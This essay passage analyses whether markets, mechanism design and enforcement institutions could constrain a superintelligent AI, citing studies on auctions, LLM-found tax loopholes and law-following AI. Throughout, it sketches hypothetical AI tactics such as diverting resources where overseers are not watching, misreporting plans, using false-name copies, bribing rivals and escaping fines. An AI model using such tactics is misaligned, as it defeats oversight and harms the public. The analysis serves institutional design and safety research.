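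People can also leave a seller more easily than they can leave a plan. Someone who dislikes a baker can go to another or open a bakery. Parson stresses that Max's authority has to be exclusive, because people would otherwise avoid its adjustments by trading elsewhere. An AI with that authority could set the value of each person's work and the price of everything they bought, which Parson describes as the capacity for "unassailable, individualized tyranny". Emigration might be the only way out, and planned economies have sometimes blocked it. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 after losing roughly three million people to the West. A market loses much of this advantage over a plan once a single agent owns most of the bakeries.

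Michael Bennett and Sean Welsh argue in Quillette's *Will AI Spell the End of Capitalism?* that markets correct mistakes because dissatisfied buyers go elsewhere. A firm that makes unwanted shoes, for example, loses money whether or not anyone in government notices. Bennett and Welsh argue that even a superintelligent central planner would lack this kind of correction.

Under a plan, people may see an error and still not correct it. In 1982 the Soviet government raised the price it paid for moleskins from 20 to 50 kopecks to encourage glove-making. Hunters delivered so many pelts that some rotted in warehouses. The ministry asked twice for a lower price, but the pricing committee, which was responsible for 24 million other prices, hadn't decided. Free Market Alternative's *AI Can't Replace Free Markets* (2025) quotes the economist Robert Heilbroner's conclusion that the planners had the information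 but lacked the motivation to act on it.

An AI could easily manage 24 million prices, so it would probably correct the price of moleskins within a day. But it would have no motive to correct an error that gave it 11 spare units of electricity. Markets don't expose every loss either. People with weaker bargaining agents may not notice that they got worse deals, as happened in Anthropic's experiment. Still, someone in a market can usually profit by exposing a rival's mistake, and nobody in a planned economy can unless its designers give someone that incentive.

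### Competing planners, votes and vetoes

People could create such a rival by asking two independent AIs for plans. If the first offers a plan worth 61, the second can win with one worth 70, and competition could push the offers towards 100. This fails if both AIs settle on offering 61, as sellers sometimes settle on a high price without an agreement. It also fails if people can't tell which plan is better. An AI that promised 110 from a plan worth 61 would then beat one that accurately promised 95.

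People could judge planners by their past results, but many results come too late. A power station may take ten years to build, and if it failed, an AI could blame unforeseeable events. Running rival plans in different regions would help, since anyone can compare food queues or hospital waiting times in two similar cities. But an AI that knew people were watching the queues might keep them short and divert resources for its own ends from less visible work, such as bridge maintenance.

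Parson's main democratic safeguard is a vote on the objective. A legislature, an election or a jury of randomly chosen citizens could set the four numbers. Even if nobody manipulates the vote, the plan may not follow the result. Suppose people vote to give the poorest tenth of the population double weight, but the AI applies a weight of 1.2. The published plan will still contain millions of plausible figures, and only someone who could repeat the calculation would find the difference. Even with a correct calculation, the vote would be an inadequate safeguard if voters had relied on the AI's own forecasts of what they would lose under each choice.

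People need less understanding to veto a plan than to write one, and a veto works well against harms they can recognise. Officials could refuse to close a hospital, for example, without knowing how the rest of the plan fits together. But they can't veto a harm they haven't noticed, and a veto would do a lot of damage if it left the economy without instructions.

A government could make its veto more useful by keeping that alternative in good condition. It might leave food and housing to ordinary markets, hold several months' supply of fuel and medicine, and pay a human office to maintain a simpler plan that people can check. If the simpler plan is worth 90, the AI has to offer the public at least 90 and can keep no more than 10 for itself. The public doesn't need to understand the AI's plan to be protected this way, but it must be able to tell whether life under it is worse than it would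 be under the simpler one. The government would also have to keep paying for the office even though its plans looked worse than the AI's every year.

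## Designed rules: whether a mechanism can withstand a smarter participant

In the planned economy, an agent that overstated how much electricity its steelworks needed could keep the surplus. Mechanism design is a branch of economics that looks for rules under which agents gain nothing from such lies. Novikov's *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) traces the field to Leonid Hurwicz's papers from 1960 onwards, and partly to the debate over planning and markets. Some of the field's results would hold however intelligent a participant was.

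### An auction that rewards honesty

Suppose a town auctions one day's use of a market stall. Every bidder hands in one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. William Vickrey analysed this kind of auction in 1961. No bidder can do better than to bid what the stall is worth to them, whatever the others do.

To prove this, suppose the stall is worth $100 to a baker, and let p be the highest bid from anyone else, which she can't affect. If she bids $100, she wins whenever p is below $100, pays p, and gains $100 − p. Bidding $120 instead changes the result only when p is between $100 and $120, and then she wins but pays more than the stall is worth to her. Bidding $80 changes the result only when p is between $80 and $100, and then she loses a stall she could have had at a profit. In every other case the result is the same, because her bid decides only whether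 she wins, not what she pays. The same reasoning applies to any other amount, so no bid does better than $100.

Economists call a mechanism strategy-proof when telling the truth is each participant's best move whatever the others do. The proof doesn't depend on how intelligent anyone is, so even a superintelligence that could predict every rival bid to the cent would gain nothing by it. It would gain a good deal in an ordinary sealed-bid auction, where winners pay their own bids. If the highest rival bid for a stall were $60, the superintelligence could win with $60.01, while a baker in its place might bid $80 to be safe.

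Weaker participants benefit only if they realise that honesty is safe, and people in experiments tend to bid too high. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran such auctions among four older AI models, with items worth between $0 and $49 to each bidder. The models bid too low, by between $0.50 and $5.30 on average. When the researchers instead showed them a rising price and asked at each step whether to stay in, the average shortfall was between $0.10 and $1.20. A rising price makes it easier to see why honesty is safe. Leaving earns nothing, and while the price is below the item's value, a bidder can stay in without risk because they can still leave later. More capable models already bid close to their true values in the sealed auction.

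### Winning every licence honestly

A strategy-proof auction stops an agent from gaining by lying, but the agent can still win everything. Suppose a government sells 100 annual fishing licences through an extension of Vickrey's auction, in which each winner pays the loss it causes the other bidders. An AI can earn $100,000 from each licence, and 100 local crews can earn $60,000 each. The AI wins all 100 licences, pays $6 million, the amount the crews would have earned, and keeps $4 million. Nobody has lied, and the licences have gone to the bidder who valued them most, but the crews can now fish only on the AI's terms.

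The AI might not need to fish better than the crews to outbid them, because a sole owner could land fewer fish and charge more for them. The auction counts only what licences are worth to the bidders, so it ignores the cost to people who eat fish.

A simple remedy is a cap, such as ten licences per owner. Like a wealth tax, it doesn't depend on officials understanding the AI's business, but they would need to know who the owners were.

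### Votes that someone can game

A legislature or committee would normally vote on the size of the cap, and voting rules are harder to protect from manipulation than auctions. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved a theorem about voting rules that don't use chance, where there are three or more possible outcomes and voters may rank them in any order. Every such rule either is a dictatorship, in which one voter always decides, or lets some voter in some situation get a better result by misreporting what they want.

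For example, suppose an AI and two people sit on a committee that ranks four projects. A project gets three points for each first place, two for each second, one for each third and none for each last. The AI wants a data centre most and a hospital second, and both people want the hospital first and the data centre second. If everyone ranks the projects honestly, the hospital wins by 8 points to 7. If the AI ranks the hospital last, the hospital's score falls to 6 and the data centre wins.

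*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites the theorem as a reason not to expect too much of mechanism design, since a strategy-proof auction for a single item is a real but narrow achievement. However, the theorem doesn't show how often voters can gain by lying. To gain by lying, the AI has to predict the other votes, and a single vote matters only when the result is close. Greater intelligence would improve the AI's predictions, but it would still have only one vote.

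Some narrower votes can't be gamed. In a majority vote between two options, nobody has a reason to lie. A committee choosing a number, such as a tax rate, can also remove any reason to lie by adopting the middle proposal, provided each voter has one favourite and likes other numbers less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose an AI wants a wealth tax of 0% and four people want 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. The middle proposal is 3%. The AI can't lower it by asking for a negative tax, because its vote is already below the middle, and asking for more than 3% would raise it. A legislature could choose the four numbers in Parson's scheme for an AI planner this way, as long as nobody's favourite value for one number depended on the others.

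Voting rules take people's opinions as given, though. An AI that persuaded two of the four people to want 0% would get 0%, and the vote would have worked as its designers intended.

### Bids under false names

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, showed that a bidder in the auction for several items can sometimes pay less by pretending to be two people. The auction for a market stall doesn't have this weakness.

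Suppose a city sells two neighbouring plots of land. A hospital needs both, so it values the pair at $8 million and either plot alone at nothing. An AI values the pair at $11 million. If the AI bids $11 million in its own name, it wins both plots and pays $8 million, the value the hospital loses by not getting them.

Now suppose the AI sets up two companies, and each bids $8 million for a different plot. Together they outbid the hospital, so each wins a plot. The auctioneer charges each winner for the value the other bidders lose because it took part. Without the first company, the others would have had $8 million of value, whether the hospital took both plots or the second company took one. With the first company in the auction, the second company still wins a plot worth $8 million according to its bid. The others therefore seem to lose nothing, and the first company pays nothing. The same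 calculation applies to the second company, so the AI gets both plots free.

The AI does take a risk, because its companies have bid $16 million for land worth $11 million to it. If the hospital had valued the pair at $15 million, each company would have paid $7 million, and the AI would have lost $3 million. The AI loses money only if the hospital's value is between $13.5 million and $16 million, so a good forecaster would know when to use false names. False names therefore restore the advantage of intelligence that the auction was supposed to remove. They can also give the land to the buyer who values it less. If the hospital valued the plots at $12 million, the AI would still win them, and would pay $8 million.

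Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction of this general kind can both remove the gain from false names and guarantee that the goods go to whoever values them most. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a later result that, under reasonable conditions, an auction of m items that is safe from false names can guarantee at most 2/(m + 1) of the best possible total value, which is two-thirds for two items and 18% for ten. Such an auction may still fail against the stronger attack in *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012), in which the bidder sees the result and then withdraws some of the names.

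False names stop working if the other bidders don't need particular combinations of goods. If the hospital valued each plot at $4 million separately, the AI's two companies would pay $4 million each, and the AI would save nothing. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves more generally that a bidder can't gain from false names if an extra good is worth less to the other bidders the more goods they already have between them.

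An agent could also pay its rivals to stay away. Suppose a town auctions a market stall that is worth $100 to an AI and $60 to its only rival. If both bid honestly, the AI pays $60 and gains $40. If the AI instead gives the rival $20 not to bid, it pays the town nothing and gains $80. The rival gains $20, and the town loses $60. The proof of strategy-proofness doesn't rule this out, because it covers only what a bidder can do inside the auction.

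### Copies that count as participants

Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, argue that existing economic institutions suit participants who learn skills slowly, keep their thoughts private and have one identity for life. An AI agent need not have any of these limits. For example, it may be easy, and perhaps legal, for software to bid under a hundred names, which people rarely do, partly because it is a nuisance.

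Gurney and Morstatter simulated a market in which 16 suppliers and one exact copy of each handled 64 route-planning tasks under three sets of rules. In one, every copy was a new supplier with its own account and pay. In another, a copy was extra capacity that belonged to the original supplier. In the third, a copy was a successor that shared its original's duties but didn't inherit its money. The agents did the same work each time, but the rules changed who owned the copies, who was responsible and who got paid.

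The simulation didn't test incentives, but this legal choice would matter a great deal in an auction. If the law treats each copy as a new supplier, an AI that wants both plots of land can send two copies to bid without using a false name. Voting has the same problem. If the AI in the wealth tax vote added four copies, each with its own vote, five of the nine votes would be for 0%, so the middle vote would also be 0%.

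A law could instead treat all copies of an agent as one participant. This would work for exact copies that officials could identify. It would be harder to apply to copies that had learned different things since they were copied, or to unrelated agents that shared a goal.

### Contracts that cannot cover everything

Auctions and votes can restrict participants to submitting a number or a ranking, but most economic relationships can't. Someone who agrees to run a hospital or supply a city with water makes thousands of later decisions, and no contract can anticipate them all. Economists call contracts with these gaps incomplete. Oliver Hart, who shared the Nobel Prize in 2016 for work on contracts, helped develop the theory that ownership matters because the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open.

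Suppose a city hires an AI to run its waterworks for 20 years under a contract that specifies price, pressure and purity. In the eighth year, a chemical that nobody had thought to test for turns up in the river. The city can order a new filter and argue about the bill afterwards if it owns the waterworks, but if the AI owns them, it can demand nearly as much as the city would pay to avoid poisoning its residents.

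A longer contract could have mentioned the chemical, but the AI would still know better than the city what else was missing. Ownership protects the city even against problems nobody foresaw. But the AI has less reason to make improvements if the city can keep the benefits. Ownership also gives the city little protection if nobody but the AI can operate the pumps.

### Searching tax law for gaps

Tax codes have the same difficulty on a larger scale, because well-paid advisers constantly look for gaps in them. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) reconstructs 36 schemes that rely on the wording of American tax law. It classes 21 as "legal cleverness", meaning they avoid tax entirely instead of postponing it or shifting income to someone who pays less.

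The researchers gave two models from 2024 the relevant laws, a taxpayer's circumstances and a goal, and asked each for a tax scheme. A tax expert judged that OpenAI's o1-preview produced a working scheme in 11 of 36 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in seven. Much stronger models now exist, so these scores probably understate what AI can do today.

One of the 11 schemes appears to be new. A taxpayer joins an investment fund that makes two opposite bets. Suppose one bet loses $100 and the other gains $100. The taxpayer owns 90% of the fund when it closes the losing bet, and can claim a $90 loss. The other members then put in more money, which reduces the taxpayer's share to 10%. When the fund closes the winning bet, the taxpayer reports a gain of only $10. The fund broke even on the bets, but the taxpayer has an $80 loss to deduct from other income. Because the fund closes both bets in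 the same tax year, the scheme avoids restrictions that Congress had placed on similar pairs of bets.

Models were worse at recognising schemes that fail. When the researchers changed one step in each of the 36 known schemes so that the scheme couldn't work, Anthropic's Claude 4 still rated 20 of them potentially viable, and OpenAI's o3 rated 12 viable. A tax office that relied on such models would waste time investigating schemes that posed no threat.

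Governments could search a law for gaps before it takes effect. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles, 2025) describes a prototype that translates tax rules into code and lets simulated taxpayers look for profitable sequences of transactions. The researchers think that with enough computing power, anyone could test every new law this way. The main obstacle was translating the rules into code, which even large language models didn't do well enough.

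Finding most of the gaps in a law may not be enough. Suppose a law has 100 gaps and the government has a 95% chance of finding each one. It will miss about five on average, and its chance of finding them all is less than 1%. For a shorter law with only ten gaps, that chance would be about 60%. Short laws are therefore easier to secure, although they may also leave more cases undecided.

Legislators can cover some of those cases with a broad standard, such as a rule that courts will disregard any transaction whose only purpose is to avoid tax. This would probably defeat the scheme with the two bets, even though nobody had thought of that scheme when legislators wrote the standard. But a judge has to decide what each transaction was for, and a superintelligence could design a transaction with another convincing purpose or argue the case better than the government's lawyers.

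### Taxes set by a learning system

Rule-makers could also let AI write the rules. In an early attempt, a team led by researchers at the software company Salesforce trained one AI to set income taxes while other AIs learned how to respond (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022, *The AI Economist*). In the main simulation, four or ten AI agents gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses over ten tax years. At the start of each year, the tax-setting AI chose a rate for each income bracket. The agents received equal shares of the revenue.

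The researchers compared the learned taxes with a standard tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. With four agents, the learned taxes did over 8% better on a measure of welfare that favours the poor, and over 12% better on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten agents, the improvements were about 2% and 8.6%.

High earners paid less tax by moving income between years so that more of it fell into brackets with low rates. This worked because the planner's rates didn't rise steadily with income. On average, they were highest on income between 39 and 160 coins a year and much lower just above that. Suppose the rate is 60% in that range and 20% everywhere else. An agent that earns 150 coins in each of two years pays about 149 coins in total tax. If it earns 300 in one year and nothing in the other, it pays about 108.

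The agents didn't bunch their income into one year under a schedule modelled on US federal income tax, because its rates rise with income and bunching would have pushed some of it into a higher bracket. This simpler schedule was harder to exploit, but the learned taxes still produced better results overall because the planner had trained against agents that used such tactics.

The program gave the agents no way to hide income, form companies or bribe the planner. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking of the tax systems depends on the agents having no other ways to respond, and on how welfare is measured. Zheng and colleagues warned against applying their results to real economies.

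### Rules that keep learning

Later projects used language models as both the workers and the planner. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), a planner adjusted the taxes of 100 simulated workers with backgrounds based on American census data. The planner achieved 90% of the best possible welfare when it left each set of taxes in place for 128 steps, but only 62–65% when it changed them every 8 or 16 steps, because the workers hadn't finished adjusting. A superintelligence might keep finding new responses for years, so a planner could never be sure that it had seen the full effect of a tax.

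A participant can also influence what the rule-maker learns. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes research on repeated auctions in which bidders exploit a seller who adapts to past bids. Suppose the town sets next year's minimum price for its market stall at 80% of this year's highest bid. An AI values the stall at $100, and nobody else will bid more than $40. If the AI bids $100, it will have to pay $80 next year. If it bids $50, it still wins this year and will pay only $40 next year. Bidding honestly is the best strategy in a single auction but not in this series, so a town that wants honest bids shouldn't let them affect later prices.

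Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Market Is the Reward* that AI traders learn to pursue whatever a market pays them for. They simulated a market in which traders bet on whether datasets would be released, while an AI monitor gathered evidence. Paying the monitor for each report encouraged it to repeat old news, and the number of contracts settled wrongly rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulation. Designing the market's functions together instead of separately raised its overall score by 79%.

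Better rules did not make the traders more equal, however. In six simulations, a stronger Claude model traded for some people and a weaker one traded for others. When the market paid its monitor for new evidence, people with the stronger model earned about 12.5 more per simulation, in the simulation's own units, than those with the weaker one. When it paid for each report, the difference was only about 2.9, too small to distinguish from chance. A market that makes good use of information may therefore widen the gap between a superintelligence and everyone else. Chen and colleagues suggest limiting this by requiring that no person end up worse off than under a reference such as the existing market.

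Rule-makers can also use an attacker to look for weaknesses. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) trained an AI to make as much money as possible from other agents in four kinds of economic interaction. It learned to make deceptive commitments without being told to, and it regularly beat agents that had done well against fixed opponents. The researchers then turned its successful attacks into short written rules for those agents, and these rules blocked most of the observed attacks.

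*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) compared eight arrangements for a market of AI traders and found mediation the most resilient. Attackers that the researchers improved through six versions reduced mediation's benefits by 13.3%, but the market never collapsed. Neither experiment involved an attacker far more capable than the people who designed the rules. A government can test its rules against today's best AI, but a superintelligence might attack them in ways that no available system could find.

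### Protections that hold at any level of intelligence

Designers who want a guarantee have to plan for the agent making the choice that is worst for them. Novikov describes a common assumption, the benevolence hypothesis, that an agent with two equally good options will choose the one its overseer prefers. A superintelligence with no interest in people would have no reason to do this. In many incentive problems, designers can give the agent a reason by adding a tiny bonus for the option they prefer.

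Several protections would then hold against an agent of any intelligence, provided their assumptions were true.

| Protection | What the agent cannot do | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction for one item | Gain by misstating what the item is worth to it | Bids don't affect later auctions, and nobody makes side deals |
| Auction of several items, with winners paying for others' losses | Gain by lying or using extra names | Extra items add less and less value for the other bidders, and nobody makes side deals |
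| Middle proposal in a vote on a number | Bring the result closer to its favourite by lying | Each agent has one vote and can't sway the others |
| Fair lottery or equal ration | Get a better chance or a larger share | Each agent counts once, and nobody can resell |
| Cap on ownership | Lawfully own more than the limit | Officials know who controls each owner |
| Right to refuse a trade | Make someone worse off than refusing would | People can judge the offer, and the agent can't make refusal more costly |

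To defeat these protections, a superintelligence would have to make one of their assumptions false, because reasoning better within the rules would not be enough. It could disguise its copies as strangers, pay rivals outside the auction, or buy up the alternatives that make it bearable for others to refuse a deal. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that automated rule design mostly assumes a finite list of actions and a fairly static environment. In an economy, the possible actions cannot all be listed and conditions keep changing.

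The middle vote, the lottery and the cap all fail if one agent can pose as many participants, so a reliable register of who controls each participant might protect people better than a better-designed auction. With such a register and a cap of ten licences per owner, an AI could win only ten of the 100 fishing licences, however well it fished or bid. The other 90 would go to other owners as long as officials kept the register accurate and the legislature kept the cap.

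## Enforcement: whether institutions could detect and punish breaches

A cap of ten fishing licences per owner protects the other crews only if someone notices when an owner acquires an eleventh and can take it away. Leonid Hurwicz, who shared a Nobel Prize for mechanism design, pointed out in his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), that the field takes much of this enforcement for granted. He distinguished the "legal" game, which contains only the moves the rules permit, from the "true" game, which also includes illegal moves and their actual consequences. A proof that honesty is a bidder's best move applies only to the legal game, because a bidder who can steal the auction's takings has a better option. According to Hurwicz, enforcement succeeds when illegal moves are less attractive than legal ones.

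The lecture's title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who warned husbands that the guards they set over their wives would need guards too, and those guards would need their own, and so on without end. Hurwicz thought the series could stop in several places. Some devices need no guard, such as spikes that burst the tyres of anyone leaving a car park by the wrong exit. Some officials are honest, and voters can dismiss those who aren't. Ambition can also lead officials to enforce the rules. In one agency where staff shared bribes with their supervisors, higher officials ran a sting operation that also advanced their own careers. But Hurwicz accepted that no arrangement could enforce some rules, such as Prohibition.

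Hurwicz also imagined guards in a circle, each watching the next, and assumed that being watched would keep each guard honest. This might work for three officials guarding a cash box, but they could watch a superintelligence all day without recognising a breach, and voters can't punish a breach they never hear about. The tyre spikes avoid this problem because they work without anyone having to understand the driver. An AI could also serve as a guard, but somebody would first have to establish that it was honest.

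### When a penalty deters

Economists have a simple test for whether a penalty deters a breach, which goes back to Gary Becker's work on crime in 1968. Let G be what the offender gains compared with its best lawful option, F the penalty, and p the chance of having to pay it. An offender that cares only about its average result will obey if

p × F > G.

To punish a breach, authorities have to detect it, prove it and collect the penalty, so the probability of punishment, p, is the product of the chances of success at each step. If they detect half of all breaches, prove 60% of those and collect 80% of the resulting penalties, p is 0.24. The penalty then has to be more than four times the gain to deter a breach.

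The EU's AI Act caps the fine for a provider of general-purpose AI models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion therefore risks at most €1.5 billion. If a breach is worth €10 billion, the company still gains €8.5 billion after the maximum fine, even if detection is certain. Its turnover would have to exceed €333 billion before a 3% fine outweighed the gain.

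A court might also make the company give back the gain. The condition then becomes p × (F + G) > G, and the €1.5 billion fine is enough if p is above 87%. The Act also lets the European Commission restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. If the company makes a quarter of its sales in the EU and keeps 30% of them as profit, three years of exclusion would cost it over €11 billion, which is a much better deterrent than the fine. But exclusion also hurts every hospital and bank that relies on the model, so officials may hesitate to use it, just as people in Thompson's zinc game tolerated theft when punishing it would have done too much harm.

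An official who knows only the average detection rate may misjudge how well the law deters a clever offender. Suppose authorities detect and punish 90% of breaches of most kinds, but only 1% of a rare kind that makes up a tenth of the total. Someone who chose a breach at random would have an 81% chance of being fined, and a fine of twice the gain would deter them. An agent that could tell the kinds apart would choose the rare one, and the fine would have to be over a hundred times the gain to deter it.

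### Why fines have a weak grip on an AI agent

A fine deters a company because the company has money, wants to keep it, and can't quickly become a different company. An AI agent may differ in all three ways.

If an agent can copy itself, punishing one copy may not deter the others. Suppose 100 copies each commit a breach worth €1 million, and each has a 2% chance of being caught and fined €20 million. On average, the authorities catch two copies and collect €40 million, while the copies gain €100 million in total. But copying also makes discovery more likely, because the authorities have an 87% chance of catching at least one copy. If the law fined all 100 copies whenever it caught one, the expected penalty would rise to more than €1.7 billion. The agent's advantage therefore depends on the law treating each copy as a separate offender.

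An agent with few assets has little to lose from a fine. If it holds €1 million and has already spent the €10 million it gained from a breach, a court can take only the €1 million, however large the fine. With an even chance of punishment, the agent's expected loss is €500,000. A deposit paid in advance would deter the breach, but at those odds it would have to exceed €20 million. Much of what an agent controls may also legally belong to other people, and a court can't seize customers' savings merely because they follow the agent's advice.

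Delay weakens penalties too, especially for an agent whose wealth grows quickly. If an agent earns a 30% annual return and a court takes five years to impose a €20 billion fine, the agent needs to set aside only about €5.4 billion today to pay it.

### An economy that outruns its institutions

*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) defines an economy as superintelligent if an AI's capability exceeds that of the institutions governing it by more than a factor λ on at least one type of task that matters for enforcement, such as checking whether transactions are lawful. The institutions' capability is measured by what they can do before their time to respond runs out, and λ must be fixed in advance at a value above 1.

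For example, suppose the threshold λ is 2 and a tax office can properly check 400 complicated transactions a month. An AI that can produce 1,000 exceeds the office's capacity by a factor of 2.5, so the economy is superintelligent. If the office bought better tools and could check 600, the factor would fall to 1.7 and the economy would no longer qualify on this task. Under this definition, a very fast trading program might make an economy superintelligent even if it could do nothing else. The definition also implies that governments could close the gap by improving their institutions as well as by restraining AI.

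Perrier then considers a famous result in economics, the second welfare theorem. It holds that, under certain assumptions, a government can reach any efficient outcome it likes by redistributing wealth and then leaving everything to the market. A government that wanted every family to afford a home would need only to give money to the poorer ones. Perrier proves that in a superintelligent economy the standard version of this argument works only if seven conditions hold:

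1. Prices exist at which people would choose the intended outcome.
2. A settled rule determines whose welfare counts, including whether any AI's does.
3. The law directly protects any right that money can't replace.
4. If an AI wants different things in different settings, a stable rule determines which of its preferences count.
5. Nobody can manipulate other people's preferences after the government has handed out the money but before they spend it.
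6. Copying, merging and self-modification either don't affect the outcome, carry a price, or fall under rules of their own.
7. Whenever the outcome looks right to the institutions, it either is as good as the intended one or shows signs of a breach that they can detect.

Meeting all seven conditions doesn't guarantee success, and failing one rules out only the standard argument. Still, the fifth condition identifies a breach that ordinary enforcement would miss. If an agent persuades families to spend their housing money on something it sells, the payments are voluntary and the accounts balance, so officials comparing the records with the law would find nothing wrong.

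The seventh condition is far stricter than what any real tax office achieves. Deterrence doesn't require meeting it, because a large enough penalty can make up for undetected breaches. But the offender must be able to pay that penalty, so several proposals focus on what an agent may have rather than what it does.

### Whether an AI could have legal standing

The simplest such rule is to deny AI agents legal personality, so that they can't own property, sign contracts or sue. An agent would then need a person or company to act for it, and courts could hold that person or company accountable. Hadfield and Koh note that companies themselves have to register with a state before they can use its courts.

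Some lawyers think an AI could already control a company that has no human owner. In 2014 the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that a person could set up a limited liability company, write an agreement committing it to follow software's decisions, and then leave it with no members. The company would remain a legal person, and the software would control its property. Many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days, so the argument depends partly on whether the founding agreement can override that rule.

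Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, agreed with Bayern and was alarmed. LoPucki's 2018 article *Algorithmic Entities* argued that software could control most kinds of company in most countries, and that such companies would do best in crime because they would have no human controller to arrest. LoPucki doubted that any single government could stop this, because companies can move to another jurisdiction and governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. The lawyer Matthew Scherer rejected Bayern's reading of the law. A court might well refuse to recognise an arrangement that no legislature had intended, and a legislature could end the dispute by requiring every company to have a human member.

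Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny legal personhood to AI. These laws don't clearly settle the dispute, because in Bayern's scheme the company is the legal person and the AI only directs it. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 comes closer to settling it, because it would also bar AI from owning property or serving as a company's director or officer.

Denying an AI property also leaves a court with nothing to take from it as punishment, as Salib and Goldstein stressed in their case for AI rights. A government therefore has to choose between being able to fine an AI agent and preventing it from lawfully building up a fortune, unless the government allows agents to own a limited amount.

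### Owners who answer for their agents

If the agent can't pay, its owner might, but officials need to know who the owner is. States have solved a similar problem for people. Hadfield and Koh trace one early solution to the Qin state in ancient China, which imposed surnames partly to collect taxes. Registering each AI agent to a person or company, one of two routes they consider, would work similarly.

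Holding that owner liable is hard. Under ordinary agency law, an employer is liable for what an employee does within the authority the employer gave or appeared to give. Someone who tells an AI to make $1 million has given it a goal and hardly any limits, so a court would struggle to decide which of its actions fell outside its authority. Strict liability, which makes the owner pay regardless of fault, would avoid that question. But Hadfield and Koh point out that even strict liability for defective products has gained exceptions for harm that nobody could foresee.

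Owners can also be too poor for liability to deter them. Suppose someone with €2 million owns an agent that has a 1% chance of causing €500 million of damage. The expected damage is €5 million, but the owner's expected loss is only €20,000. A €100,000 safety check that removed the danger would save society far more than it cost, but the owner would lose money by paying for it. Compulsory insurance could correct this, because an insurer that had to cover all the damage would charge about €5 million without the check and very little with it. But insurers need past claims to set premiums, and there are none for a superintelligence.

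A bad reputation could also deter misconduct if other traders could look up what an agent had done before. Hadfield and Koh cite a mathematical study by Pei of communities whose members can tamper with their own records. Cooperation always broke down when members lived very long, but sometimes survived when they lived for a medium length of time. An AI with backups could last indefinitely, so records of its conduct would be of little use unless someone else kept them.

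### Limits on computing power

An agent needs computers to think, copy itself and act, and large numbers of computers are hard to overlook. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips, each using about a kilowatt, draws as much electricity as about 80,000 American homes. A government could cap the computing power any one agent controls and check compliance by inspecting buildings and chip sales, without having to understand the agent's plans. The AI Act already imposes extra duties for models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but it doesn't limit how much computing power anyone may use.

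A fixed cap on computing power would weaken over time. If researchers halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after five years an agent could do within the cap what would originally have taken 32 times as much. Legislators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would affect more ordinary businesses. A cap set before a superintelligence existed might still prevent anyone from building one for some years.

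### AI trained to obey the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that companies design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes work such as government, and that the law place duties directly on the agents. An agent would remain loyal to its user, but only within the law. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman".

O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about a government staffed by AI agents that obey every order. A minister who wants to spy illegally on opponents today needs officials to do it, and some may refuse. Such agents would remove that obstacle, and suing the state afterwards often fails because legal immunities protect it and its officials. Owner liability is therefore weakest in the case they consider most dangerous, and they propose law-following AI as a complement to it.

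Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few laws into code, which works for speed limits but not for a standard such as "reasonable care". O'Keefe and colleagues argue that today's AI systems can read and reason about laws with some reliability. They expect future agents to be able to keep up with changes in the law and ask a lawyer about hard cases. They note that leading AI companies already instruct their agents to obey the law.

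The deterrence condition assumes that every agent is like the "bad man" described by the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes in 1897, who cares about the law only because of the penalties. O'Keefe and colleagues instead want agents to have "a strong motivation to obey the law" as a basic drive. Such an agent would turn down the €10 billion breach even if nobody could ever detect it, whereas fines, registers and insurance policies cannot deter an undetectable breach.

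*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds a parallel in Spain for putting legal duties on an AI that isn't a legal person. Spanish law recognises entities without legal personality, and an inheritance that no heir has yet accepted, for instance, can owe tax. A harder problem is knowing whether training an AI to follow the law has worked. An AI that obeys the law because it values doing so and one that obeys because it expects an inspection may behave identically until the inspections stop. The proposal also doesn't prevent an AI from dominating an economy lawfully, for example by buying one steelworks after another.

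Much of the detail of law-following AI is unsettled. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open exactly when the law should require such agents. More than forty scholars worked on the idea at a three-day workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise their discussions without claiming a consensus.

### What it would cost to keep agents out

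A government that trusted none of these measures could ban autonomous agents and allow only AI that assists people. In the RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) estimates how much growth such a ban would prevent. In the report's "Tool World" scenario, AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In its "Agent World" scenario, AI systems do the work themselves and can multiply, so the size of the human population no longer limits the supply of researchers.

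Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045. On average, output grew 2.0% a year with tools and 5.8% with agents, and the agent economy ended up 3.55 times as large as the tool economy. A few runs with explosive growth account for much of that figure. The median growth rate with agents was 4.6%, which would make the economy about 1.7 times as large as one with tools after 20 years. The tool economy did better in about 2% of runs.

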